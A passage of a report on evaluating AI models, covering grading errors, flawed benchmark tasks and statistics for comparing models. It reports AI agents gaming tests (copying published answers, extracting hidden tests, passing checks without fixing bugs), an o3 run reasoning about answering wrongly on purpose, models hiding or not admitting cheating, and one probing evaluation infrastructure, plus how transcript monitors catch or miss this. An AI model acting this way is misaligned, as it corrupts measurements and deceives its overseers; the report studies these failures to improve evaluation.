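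*Spurious Rewards* reported a score of about 49% for its starting model, whereas a standardised evaluation gave that model 64.3%. If the trained model's score of about 70% is right, the gain from random rewards shrinks from 21 points to 6. On this reading, training mostly taught the model to put its answers in a format the harness could parse.

But that calculation compares scores from two different harnesses. A better harness might also have raised the trained model's score, perhaps by the same 15 points, in which case the original gain would remain. Checking this requires grading both sets of outputs with the same rule. Reading the outputs would also test the explanation directly, by showing how many of the starting model's zeros were extraction errors.

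Chandak and colleagues could do neither, so they tried to guess what had gone wrong in each paper from whatever settings it reported. Their critique is good evidence that the published gains were unreliable, but much weaker evidence of how large the real gains were. They asked future authors to publish the trained models and the output for each item. Later, in *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) link the conflicting conclusions to another factor, how well the starting model already suits the task.

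### Wrong keys and faulty tests

Benchmark errors can also raise scores. In June 2023, *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* (Zhang, Florin et al., 2023) presented 4,550 questions from MIT courses in mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science. Social media users spread its finding that GPT-4 had scored 100%.

Three MIT students, Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, read the published dataset and became suspicious of it within two hours. Analytics India Magazine reported that they found incomplete questions. If a question lacks information needed to solve it, a correct answer is suspect, because the model must have guessed or got the information elsewhere. The students concluded that answers had leaked into the test, and according to iSchools' *News Feature*, they also objected to the study's use of few-shot prompting, in which the prompt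 includes solved examples. The paper's authors had said they reviewed the dataset by hand. They withdrew the paper on 24 June, about a week after the students first read it.

The students also ran GPT-4 on the questions without solved examples. Of the first 96 answers they graded, about 58% were correct and 32% wrong, with the rest invalid or mostly correct. The check was unfinished, volunteers did some of the grading, and the prompting method was simpler than the original, so the result doesn't give a corrected figure to replace the 100%. The students couldn't have done this work from the average score alone; they needed the published questions, though not the raw outputs.

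OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified is the most important recent case. The benchmark contains 500 programming tasks from real open-source projects. A model receives the project's code and a description of a problem, and hidden tests check whether its changes solve the problem. OpenAI created this set in 2024 to remove unfair tasks from an older benchmark. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks.

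By early 2026 the best score had reached 80.9% and was rising slowly. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. It took the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 independent runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each of them. Another team checked every problem they flagged. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws:

| Flaw | Share of the 138 | Tasks (calculated) |
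|---|---|---|
| Tests demand particular details of the code, such as a function name | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for features that the description leaves out | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other flaws | 5.1% | 7 |

A task from SymPy, a mathematics package, has the missing-feature flaw. The original programmer fixed three faults in one change, and the hidden tests cover all three, but the task description mentions only one. Models often fixed that one correctly but still failed the tests.

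The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model had trouble with them, and unfair tests are one cause of such trouble. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of all 500. If the reviewers were right, that is a minimum, because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. Tests for those tasks are less likely to reject correct solutions, since o3 passed them consistently, but they could still accept bad solutions, which an audit of failures would miss.

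If the 82 tasks were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which suggested that it had seen some of the material in training. In one case, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned both the parameter and the software version that introduced it. In the final score, this would have counted as an ordinary success.

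OpenAI found all of this from its own runs, with engineers it had recruited. The audit therefore supports keeping and reading outputs, but it doesn't show that evaluators have to publish them. It also shows that careful review before release isn't enough, because three engineers had approved each of these tasks two years earlier. Outsiders can check OpenAI's examples because the tasks and tests are public.

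Some tasks fail for reasons unrelated to the model or the tests' demands. Epoch AI excludes 16 *SWE-bench Verified* tasks that don't run reliably on its machines, for instance because a test needs network access. Of the benchmark's 500 tasks, OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A model that passes 75% of 477 tasks would score just under 72% if the other 23 counted as failures, so readers need the list of included tasks even to compare two averages.

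After the audit, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation later in 2026, when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. This time OpenAI screened all the tasks, using a program that examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. The program flagged 286 tasks, which two groups then reviewed separately. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 broken, and human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken.

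Some of these tasks had the opposite fault, tests so weak that an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers chose this as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents. The published scores also suggest that broken tasks can produce passes. The best model passed 80.3% of the 731 tasks, or about 587, but only 482 to 531 tasks were sound, depending on which review is right. At least 56 of its passes, and possibly more than 105, must have come from tasks that one of the reviews judged broken. (Agents that deliberately exploit a test are a different matter, since even a good test may be open to that.)

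This was also discovered internally. The screening relied on the models' attempts and traces of their failures, which an outsider could have examined only if someone had published them.

Some questions have no single right answer. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, collected financial models that different professionals had built for the same companies, and graded each one using another as the answer key. The median score was 0.33 out of 1. None of the 14 pairs of share-price estimates based on the same year's accounts agreed to within 10%. An AI system could therefore match professional standards and still fail a test that uses one analyst's spreadsheet as the key. Lu and colleagues instead accept a range of values for some judgments. If evaluators publish the numbers behind each score, others can apply such a range later.

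### When a model does the grading

Evaluators can't grade an essay or a spreadsheet with fixed rules, and such rules can fail on ordinary answers in unexpected forms. Evaluators therefore increasingly ask a language model to extract the answer, grade it or both. This solves many formatting problems, such as those with boxes and backticks, but the model's prompts and outputs can also contain errors.

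To let others re-examine these grades, an evaluator has to store:

- the full grader prompt, including any checklist and the reference answer it contained
- the exact version of the grading model and its settings
- the grader's complete reply, as well as the verdict taken from it
- every vote, if the evaluator asked more than once or used several graders.

The votes matter because the final score doesn't show disagreement. An item that passed by two votes to one gets the same score as one that passed three to nil, but it is a better candidate for a human check.

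Stored replies allow two kinds of re-grading. The easier kind is to read the old verdicts again with a new program. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, did this for all 486,620 replies from its grading model, covering 48,662 questions and ten tested models. Fewer than 0.01% of the replies to open-ended questions needed a more forgiving program. This rules out a fault like the one with the backticks, in which correct content is lost because of its format. It doesn't show that the verdicts were right, because a grader can give a wrong verdict in the correct format, so the audit tested that separately with human checks and deliberately difficult cases.

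The other kind, which costs more, uses a new grader to score the old answers. Lu and colleagues replaced Claude Opus 4.8 with GPT-5.6 Sol as the grader and got nearly the same ranking of AI agents. This supports the ranking but is weaker evidence about individual grades. In their test, ordinary code determines 54% of the scored results, so those stay the same whichever model grades the rest.

Estimating a grader's error rate requires human review. The usual method is to have someone regrade a random sample of answers without seeing the grader's verdicts, then count the disagreements. If the reviewer finds one error in 200 answers, the estimate is 0.5%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.8% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval).

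Evaluators often take shortcuts that make their estimates of extraction and grading errors less certain. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports 99.5% accuracy for both extraction and grading in a sample of 200 answers, but people reviewed only the 34 that a text-matching program flagged as suspicious and 10 of the others, leaving 156 unread. Even if they found no errors in those 10, an error rate of up to 26% among the unflagged answers would still be plausible.

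*LogicSkills* (2026), a benchmark of formal logic, used a similar procedure for 100 extracted answers. GPT-4o flagged five, and a human reviewer confirmed one clear error and called another ambiguous. In the clear case, the model had changed part of its solution halfway through and the extractor kept the old version. The cybersecurity audit describes a related case where a model names the right type of software weakness, later contradicts itself and never settles on an answer. The audit's grader correctly recorded no answer. Text matching can easily miss such cases because the right words appear in the output.

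A check can also detect errors in only one direction. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) had a reviewer read answers that the harness had marked wrong or failed to extract. The reviewer disagreed with the extraction in 17 of 1,280 cases, 10 of them on the TruthfulQA benchmark. For the multiple-choice and short-answer tests, the reviewer didn't read any answers marked right, so the check couldn't find wrong answers that the harness had accepted.

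Both directions matter for correcting an average. Let *t* be the share of answers that are truly correct, *a* the share of correct answers that the grader rejects, and *b* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The published score *s* is then

*s* = *t*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *t*)*b*,

and solving for *t* gives

*t* = (*s* − *b*) / (1 − *a* − *b*).

In the invented arithmetic test, the harness rejected 12 of the first model's 80 correct answers, so *a* is 0.15. It accepted no wrong answers, so *b* is 0. Dividing the published 68% by 0.85 gives the true 80%. But the second model wrote plain digits, and the harness rejected none of its correct answers. Applying the same correction to its 75% would raise it to 88% and rank the weaker model first again. An error rate measured on one model's answers may be wrong for another's, so the hand-checked sample has to include enough answers from each model.

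## Unintended solutions found in agent transcripts

A question-answering model without tools can only write a reply. If the answer key is right and the grader works, a correct reply means that the model knew the answer, worked it out, guessed it or remembered it from training. An agent can also run commands, edit files and search the web, so it can score 1 by solving the task, finding someone else's answer, or satisfying a test that doesn't check what its designers intended. A bug fix that the agent copied from a later version of the software can be identical to one it wrote itself, but the transcripts would differ.

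An unintended solution is a way of earning the score without doing what the item's designers meant to test. Researchers also call this cheating, reward hacking or taking a shortcut.

### Where the line falls

An agent that disables the check it was supposed to satisfy clearly hasn't fixed the bug, but looking things up is harder to classify. Programmers routinely read documentation, so an agent that reads it is working realistically. An agent that reads a published solution to the item it is being tested on has skipped the work, but it may have used the same search tool, and the task may not have forbidden either search.

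Hamin and Edelman, in a 2025 write-up for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, judge such cases by what the evaluator intended. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it was built, in a way that undermines the measurement. CAISI's *Background* adds that whether a model cheated doesn't depend on the written rules or on whether the model understood them.

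CAISI had good reason to distrust the written rules, since its own were too loose for one benchmark and too strict for another. In Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles where the agent has to find a secret string, CAISI's instructions never told agents not to look up published solutions. In CVE-Bench, the agent attacks a server through a specified software vulnerability. The instructions banned looking up any additional information about the vulnerability, which could rule out downloading the server's source code, something human researchers often do. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI treats looking up solutions as cheating and downloading the source code as legitimate, and it has rewritten the instructions to match.

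The drawback is that an outsider can't look up an evaluator's intention. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, uses a more rule-based definition for its own tests. It covers exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task disallows. If an agent finds a published answer with an unrestricted search tool, that might count under CAISI's definition but not METR's. Two careful evaluators could therefore score the same run differently, and a reader who wants to apply a third standard needs the agent's instructions and permissions as well as its actions. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, compares logging methods on ten items, including permissions.

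Some people would object to treating unintended solutions as a separate category, because an agent that finds the answer online has been resourceful and employers care about results. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, respond that a benchmark exists to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere. This seems right for looked-up answers, because a bug that nobody has fixed has no published fix to copy. It is less convincing when the shortcut would also work in real life. Some CVE-Bench agents knocked the server offline by overloading it and never touched the specified vulnerability. An analyst testing whether the agent can exploit vulnerabilities would count that as a failure, but one testing whether it can take a server down might reasonably count it as a success.

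### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks, using more than one scaffold on several of the benchmarks. The 21,730 attempts, which they call rollouts, cost about $40,000. They published all the logs, which contain 2.5 billion tokens of model calls.

They also had GPT-5 read 2,184 of the transcripts using Docent, a tool for searching agent logs. These transcripts came from four benchmarks: AssistantBench (research questions for web-browsing agents), CORE-Bench, SciCode (scientific programming) and the airline part of TAU-bench (customer service).

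Kapoor and colleagues report eight cases on AssistantBench in which an agent found the benchmark's answer online, either in a dataset on Hugging Face or in a research paper. The study's abstract describes agents searching for the benchmark "instead of solving a task", but the three examples printed in the study are milder. In one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a page from the benchmark, noted that it was a benchmark task and kept looking for a proper source. In another, the same model found the answer and planned a further search to verify it. In the third, GPT-4.1 saw the answer in a summary of a paper and then submitted a blank. Kapoor and colleagues say that the model decided not to use the answer, but the printed log reads more as if it never recognised the answer. *Log analysis is necessary*, which shares several authors with the study, later describes the agents as copying the answers. Some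 agents in the other five cases may have done so, which anyone can check in the public logs.

On CORE-Bench, where agents are supposed to run a paper's code, some agents searched the code for a figure's label without running anything, and others guessed from background knowledge or typed plausible numbers into the script. On SciCode, one agent returned a grid of zeros instead of calculating the answer. These shortcuts inflate a score only when the grader accepts the result, and every agent solved fewer than 10% of the full SciCode tasks.

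The most serious finding concerned TAU-bench, a benchmark developed by a company called Sierra. Its official code includes a scaffold that shows the agent some worked examples before each task. Kapoor and colleagues, who were not involved in developing the benchmark, used this scaffold for all their TAU-bench runs, which cost about $1,000. When they read the logs of those runs, they discovered that the file of examples contained items from the test itself, and they threw out every result from that scaffold. Re-running the test with the same scaffold would have reproduced the inflated scores.

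Kapoor and colleagues write that the flaw would have gone unnoticed without automated log analysis. That may be too strong, because someone could have found it by comparing the example file with the test items, though they would have needed a reason to suspect the file.

People checked the automated reader by reviewing a sample of the transcripts it had flagged and calculating its precision, the share of flags that were correct.

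| Benchmark | What the reader was looking for | Flags checked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | Violated instructions | 49 | 0.87 |
| TAU-bench | Violated instructions | 36 | 0.94 |
| CORE-Bench | The agent verifying its own work | 31 | 1.00 |

None of the three checks covers the question about cheating, so they support the eight AssistantBench cases only indirectly. The samples are also small, so even where all 31 flags were correct, the true precision could plausibly be as low as 0.89. Precision also doesn't measure missed cases. Kapoor and colleagues chose to measure precision because confirming a flag is much easier than searching long transcripts for something the reader overlooked.

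### Old logs and public logs

CAISI built an automated reader and ran it over transcripts from past evaluations, which it had collected for other purposes. Staff then confirmed each successful case by hand. The rates are lower bounds because the reader may have missed some cases.

| Benchmark | What the agents did | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found solutions online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read a later version of the code | 0.1% |
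| SWE-bench Verified | Wrote code that passed the tests without fixing the problem | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | Brought about the required effect without the specified vulnerability | 4.8% |

These figures are small, but they are averages over several models. All five SWE-bench Verified passes in the third row came from one of the five models, o4-mini, and make up 1% of its 498 tasks. On Cybench, CAISI found three cases from GPT-5, one from o3 and none from the other models. When only some models use a loophole, models that keep to the intended task score lower relative to them.

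Failed attempts were much more common. Every model that CAISI checked tried at least once to guess a Cybench string from the wording of the puzzle, and none succeeded. Researchers studying model behavior would want to count those attempts, but they don't affect the accuracy of the scores.

CAISI found all this in private logs, much as OpenAI did in its audits of coding benchmarks, but one of CAISI's searches followed up a discovery by outsiders. Users of SWE-bench Verified had noticed that agents could look through a project's stored history and find changes that programmers made after the bug report, sometimes including the fix. SWE-bench hosts the logs of submissions to its leaderboard, so other people could assess how much the loophole had affected the published results. CAISI searched its own logs for the same behaviour and found that Claude Opus 4 had viewed later changes, but never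 the official fix for the bug it was working on.

CAISI also learned from other evaluators' public transcripts that they had run SWE-bench Verified without internet access, which CAISI had been allowing. The benchmark's documentation didn't clearly specify whether to allow it.

Outsiders also found the problems at Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks whose participants run their own agents and submit the results. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* describes several abuses that community members identified. One company had stored encrypted solutions inside its agent program. Another had uploaded the tests with its agent, which the company said was an accident. A third company's agent downloaded solutions from the web and put them into its own instruction file. Terminal-Bench removed the first two from the leaderboard and changed the third's affected scores to 0.

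Participants must now supply a transcript for every attempt that passes. A model checks these for unintended solutions, which score 0, and participants can challenge its findings. The organisers plan to publish this automated judge so that people can test their own submissions first. Requiring transcripts only for passes is a sensible way to catch inflated scores, but it won't help find correct work that a faulty test has rejected, because failed attempts don't require transcripts.

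### The argument for log analysis

Kirgis and colleagues at Princeton, the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, Transluce (which makes Docent) and elsewhere generalize from cases like these. They argue that people draw three conclusions from a benchmark score: that the agent has the ability the test names, that the ability will carry over to real work, and that the agent is safe to use. A list of passes and failures can't confirm any of these. The first is undermined if the agent looked up the answer. Against the second, they cite a METR study in which software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the SWE-bench solutions that passed. Against the third, they cite customer-service agents that charged or refunded customers more than double the correct amount.

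They want evaluators to keep the inputs, execution and outputs of each run, which largely overlap with the agent record described earlier. The inputs also include the task's constraints and any system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the task). These can be hard to assemble because the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's provider may each add instructions. The execution includes the model's reasoning where available, and the outputs include the grader's rubric.

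The paper's method has four principles:

1. Decide what the analysis should establish. A search for rare and dangerous acts, such as deleting a database, can tolerate false alarms but not missed cases. An estimate of how some behaviour affects success has to control both.
2. Check that the logs contain what the question requires. Nobody can decide whether an agent broke the rules without the full instructions.
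3. Write a rubric, a step-by-step procedure for labelling transcripts. Refine it on examples, then compare its labels with people's labels on transcripts that played no part in the refining.
4. Count how often the behaviour occurs in passes and in failures before claiming that it affects the score. If nearly all the cheating occurs in failed attempts, the average is not much too high.

The authors tried the method on TAU-bench Airline with 13 models. They concluded that 25 of its 50 tasks were flawed, with errors in the database or grading, ambiguous instructions, or an answer key that contradicted the airline's policy. When they dropped the flawed tasks, the models' average chance of succeeding at a task five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

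The doubling of the average is weak evidence that the dropped tasks were at fault. The two averages imply that models scored five out of five on only about 1.6% of those tasks, and removing the half of a test that almost no model passes will roughly double the average whatever the reason for the failures. Better evidence comes from reading the tasks and from a team at Amazon, which had independently flagged 24 tasks, 20 of them among the 25.

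The paper also cites two scoring errors that made models look worse than they were. A bug in the scoring of HCAST, a set of software tasks that METR uses, led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On CORE-Bench, the grader accepted too narrow a range of numbers, which led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5. Insiders reported both errors on the social network X. METR reported the first, and Sayash Kapoor, whose group runs the official CORE-Bench leaderboard, reported the second. The paper doesn't specify whether the percentages are percentage points or proportions of the score, so readers can't use them to calculate corrected results.

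Kirgis and colleagues argue that better benchmarks won't remove the need to read logs, because designers can't foresee every shortcut, especially as agents improve and tasks get longer. Experience so far supports them. After reading transcripts, CAISI began running its coding tests offline, which blocks a whole group of shortcuts.

Kirgis and colleagues also ask for release by default, with restricted access where necessary. The discoveries at SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench support that request better than many of the paper's cases, which come from organisations that read their own files.

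### One model, three time horizons

How unintended solutions are scored hardly matters when they are rare, but it mattered a great deal in the evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that METR published in June 2026.

METR reports a model's "50% time horizon", the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR records how long skilled people take on each of its software tasks and fits a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested on the same scaffold. On one task, it used its intermediate submissions to obtain information about the hidden tests, and on another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

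| How METR treated the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both.

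A model's success rate depends on how the evaluator counts attempts that pass by cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two properly, passes five by cheating and fails three. Its success rate is 20% if the five count as failures, 70% if they count as successes, and 40% (two out of five) if the evaluator leaves them out. The 20% figure is too low if the model could have solved some of the five honestly. The 40% figure is too high if the model cheats mainly on tasks that it can't solve. In METR's case, leaving out the cheating attempts also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

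Readers can use the transcripts to identify attempts that may be disputed, but to learn what the model would have done without the shortcut, an evaluator has to close the loophole and run the task again. Even then, the result may depend on the wording of the scaffold or task instructions, which METR believes can influence how often a model cheats.

METR is an outside evaluator, but it had access that the public did not, including to the model's unedited reasoning. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post. METR reports that this review didn't change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. It judged that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The three totals let readers choose between three rules, but a reader who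 finds METR's definition of cheating too strict or too lenient would need the verdicts on individual runs.

### Reading thousands of transcripts

No evaluator has the staff to read every transcript, and spot checks will usually miss behaviour that occurs once in several hundred runs. Evaluators typically have language models read all the transcripts and people check what the models flag.

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a typical system. Three different models each receive the transcript, the original score, the intended solution and a rubric. The rubric lists the known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what to flag and what to ignore, and has an "other" category for anything new. Each model returns its findings with a reason, the numbers of the relevant messages and a confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI reported cases with an average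 confidence of at least 5.

The first versions of CAISI's reviewers raised too many alarms, partly by design. CAISI had them flag almost anything, such as every internet search, because discarding false alarms is easier than finding cases that nobody flagged. The reviewers had particular trouble with the hacking puzzles, whose designers hide the secret strings in many strange places, and often mistook a legitimate solution for a trick. Giving the reviewers the intended solution helped a lot, as did clearer rules in the agents' instructions.

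False alarms matter more when cheating is rare. Let *p* be the share of transcripts that contain an unintended solution, *r* the share of those that the reader flags, and *f* the share of innocent transcripts that it flags by mistake. The share of flags that are correct is then

*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

If 0.3% of 10,000 transcripts contain cheating, a reader that catches 90% of the cheating and wrongly flags 1% of the other transcripts will flag 27 real cases and about 100 innocent ones. Only about 21% of the flags are correct, so publishing the raw count would overstate the amount of cheating more than fourfold. However, 127 transcripts are few enough for people to check and remove the false alarms.

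The three missed cases are harder to find because they are among nearly 9,900 unflagged transcripts. That is about one in every 3,300, so a random sample of a few hundred will probably contain none. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested its monitor on cheating examples that people had already identified. This is a reasonable way to estimate the miss rate for known tricks, but the test set can't include tricks that neither people nor monitors have noticed, and AISI presents its counts as lower bounds.

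Kirgis and colleagues consider the objection that automated reading recreates the problems it was supposed to solve, since it relies on an unreliable model to judge another model. They reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a transcript is much easier than completing a long task. Their TAU-bench results give some indication of accuracy, though the models there were looking for flawed tasks rather than cheating. Of the 25 tasks that people judged to be flawed, GPT-5 flagged 23 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 24, but they also wrongly flagged 12 and 9, respectively, of the other 25. These figures may overstate the models' accuracy, because the authors did their manual check after obtaining an initial set of automated labels. Human judgment is an imperfect standard too, as the authors and the Amazon team disagreed about 9 of the 50 tasks.

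Many transcripts include the model's written reasoning, which can seem to admit to unintended behavior. Kirgis and colleagues cite a run in which OpenAI's o3 wrote that it should answer physics questions wrongly to avoid a penalty for doing too well. From the final answers alone, o3 would have seemed not to know the physics. But a model's written reasoning may not match what caused its action. In another run, o3 considered underperforming and then answered honestly, so flagging transcripts for suspicious reasoning would have flagged a valid result.

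The opposite error may be more common. AISI gave hacking tests to three models from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, and all five tried to cheat. According to the AISI report, as quoted by CyberScoop, the models often did not mention cheating in their reasoning and did not reliably admit it when asked. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that the models, when questioned afterwards, called their conduct wrong less than half the time. A monitor that relied on stated intentions would have missed many of these cases. Judging what the agent did is safer, and CAISI's definition requires only that.

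Sometimes the warning comes from a source other than the transcripts. In one of AISI's tests, a configuration mistake had made the task impossible, and the model set off a security alert by trying to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure from an outside service. AISI reports that the attempt did no damage.

METR took some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse conduct. It added that a future model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, since it might have learned to avoid detection. Clean transcripts alone would not distinguish such a model from one that behaved well.

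## What item-level scores show that averages cannot

A file of item-level scores can be as simple as a table of ones and zeros, with a row for each item and a column for each model, so it takes much less work to read than transcripts do. A reader can use it to settle questions that two averages leave open, starting with whether one model is better than another, though it doesn't show why an answer got its score.

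### Comparing two models on the same items

Suppose two models take the same 1,000-item test and score 80% and 82%. The second may be better, or the test may happen to include a few more items that suit it. The usual check divides the gap by its standard error, which is roughly the size of gap that chance alone would produce. If the two scores *p*₁ and *p*₂ are independent and each covers *n* items, then

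*z* = (*p*₂ − *p*₁) / √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*).

Here *z* is about 1.1. Researchers usually want at least 1.96, which chance alone would reach only 5% of the time, so they would dismiss the gap.

But the scores aren't independent, because both models answered the same questions. Items that both solve or both fail say nothing about which model is better. Let *b* be the number of items that only the second model solves and *c* the number that only the first solves. The paired version of the test is

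*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*).

| | Similar models | Dissimilar models |
|---|---|---|
| Both solve | 760 | 660 |
| Only the second solves | 60 | 160 |
| Only the first solves | 40 | 140 |
| Neither solves | 140 | 40 |
| Average scores | 80% and 82% | 80% and 82% |
| Paired *z* | 2.0 | 1.15 |

A reader who has only the averages cannot tell these two cases apart. The averages fix *b* − *c* at 20, but *b* + *c*, the number of items on which the models disagree, could be anything from 20 to 380, so the paired *z* could be anywhere from 4.5 down to 1.0. Treating the scores as independent amounts to assuming that the models disagree on 308 items.

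The 2.0 is still a borderline result. The square of the paired *z* is the statistic in McNemar's test, and *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter version that subtracts 1 from the gap between *b* and *c* before squaring it. That gives 3.61, just short of the usual threshold of 3.84. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) uses an exact version, which calculates the probability that 100 fair coin flips would split at least as unevenly as 60 to 40. That probability is 5.7%. A reader with the item-level scores can try all three versions. The Ukrainian study published these scores for all 19 models, so anyone can recompute its figures without running a model.

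If items carry partial credit, the analyst takes the difference *d*ᵢ between the two models' scores on each item, and the mean difference *d̄*. The standard error, in a formula that *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) credits to Miller, is

√(Σ(*d*ᵢ − *d̄*)² / (*n*(*n* − 1))).

This is smaller than the unpaired figure whenever the two models tend to do well on the same items.

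Pairing helps most when the models are nearly identical, such as a model and a compressed copy of it. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses a one-sided McNemar test to detect small losses in such copies. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) compared two compressed versions of one model that scored within 0.58 points of each other on 1,000 school arithmetic problems. Between the first version and the second, 9.1% of the items went from right to wrong and 8.5% went from wrong to right. This was the most extreme of eight such comparisons, but the pattern is common. Across 1,707 comparisons that Singh collected from public item-level files, the typical share of items that changed was about five times the typical change in the average. The two averages were identical in 145 of these comparisons, but in 128 of those the models solved different items.

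Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that two models are equivalent, since a short test may be unable to detect anything. By Singh's formula, a claim that they are equal to within a margin *m* requires about

*n* = *q* × (2.49 / *m*)²

items, where *q* is the share of items on which the models disagree. (Singh presents this as enough for an 80% chance of confirming equivalence if the models really are equal. But the test has to rule out a gap of *m* in both directions, which lowers the chance to about 60%. For 80%, the 2.49 becomes 2.93, and models that differ slightly need more items still.) The two compressed versions disagreed on 17.7% of items, so by this formula a margin of two points would require 2,730 items, nearly three times the number in the test. Across all 1,707 comparisons, the typical requirement was 1,855 items with pairing and 7,722 without. The saving is available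 only to people who have the item-level results, which none of the 16 equivalence claims that Singh audited supplied for the tasks in question.

### Grouped items and repeated attempts

These formulas assume that the items are independent. On a reading test like DROP, several questions may concern the same paragraph, and a model that misreads the paragraph may get all of them wrong. If a model scores 80% on a test of 100 paragraphs with ten questions each, the standard error is about 1.3 points when the questions are independent. If the model always gets a paragraph's ten questions either all right or all wrong, the test has only 100 independent parts, and the standard error is 4 points.

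Most tests lie between these extremes. The corrected formula, which the *Statistical Methods* paper also takes from Miller, is

SE = √(SE₀² + (1/*n*²) Σ(*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*)),

where SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, *s̄* is the average score, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different items in the same group. If the items in a group tend to succeed or fail together, the sum is positive and the uncertainty grows. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, gets at the same thing by resampling: it draws whole groups at random, many times over, and records how much the average moves. Both methods need a field that identifies each item's group as well as the scores.

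Repeated attempts at an item also form a group. They measure consistency but add no new questions, so five attempts at each of 1,000 items aren't equivalent to 5,000 items. Suppose two models average 50% over three attempts. One solves half the items every time and never solves the rest. The other has an even chance on every item at every attempt. The first solves 50% of the items in all three attempts, and the second only 12.5%. A user who needs reliable answers on a known kind of task would prefer the first, but one who can check answers and try again might prefer the second, which solves 87.5% of the items at least once.

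Real models are consistent on some tasks and inconsistent on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of a GPT-5 agent on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Chance findings

With item-level scores, an analyst can compare models on any subset of items, such as questions about law, questions with long prompts or questions written after a certain date. The more subsets she tries, the more likely she is to find a difference that is due to chance. If two equally good models take a test with 20 independent subjects, and she applies the 5% significance threshold to each subject, she has a 64% chance of at least one false finding. Comparing every pair among 15 models takes 105 tests, about five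 of which would pass the threshold by chance if all the models were equally good.

*evalci* corrects for multiple comparisons with standard methods such as Holm's. With 20 tests, the strongest result has to meet a threshold of 0.25% instead of 5%, the next has to meet 0.26%, and so on. The library runs all the comparisons before it reports any, so users can't count only the ones they liked. It can't stop someone from searching public records for weeks and publishing only the best result. That is a drawback of releasing the records, although a sceptic can use the same records to look for the effect in other models' scores.

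### Difficulty and discrimination

Educational testing has long used two statistics to check individual items. Difficulty is the average score on an item across test-takers, so a higher figure means an easier item. Discrimination is the correlation between test-takers' scores on the item and their scores on the rest of the test. It is high when strong test-takers succeed on the item and weak ones fail.

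| | Score on the rest of the test | Item A | Item B | Item C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 90% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 80% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Model 3 | 60% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Model 4 | 50% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Difficulty | | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
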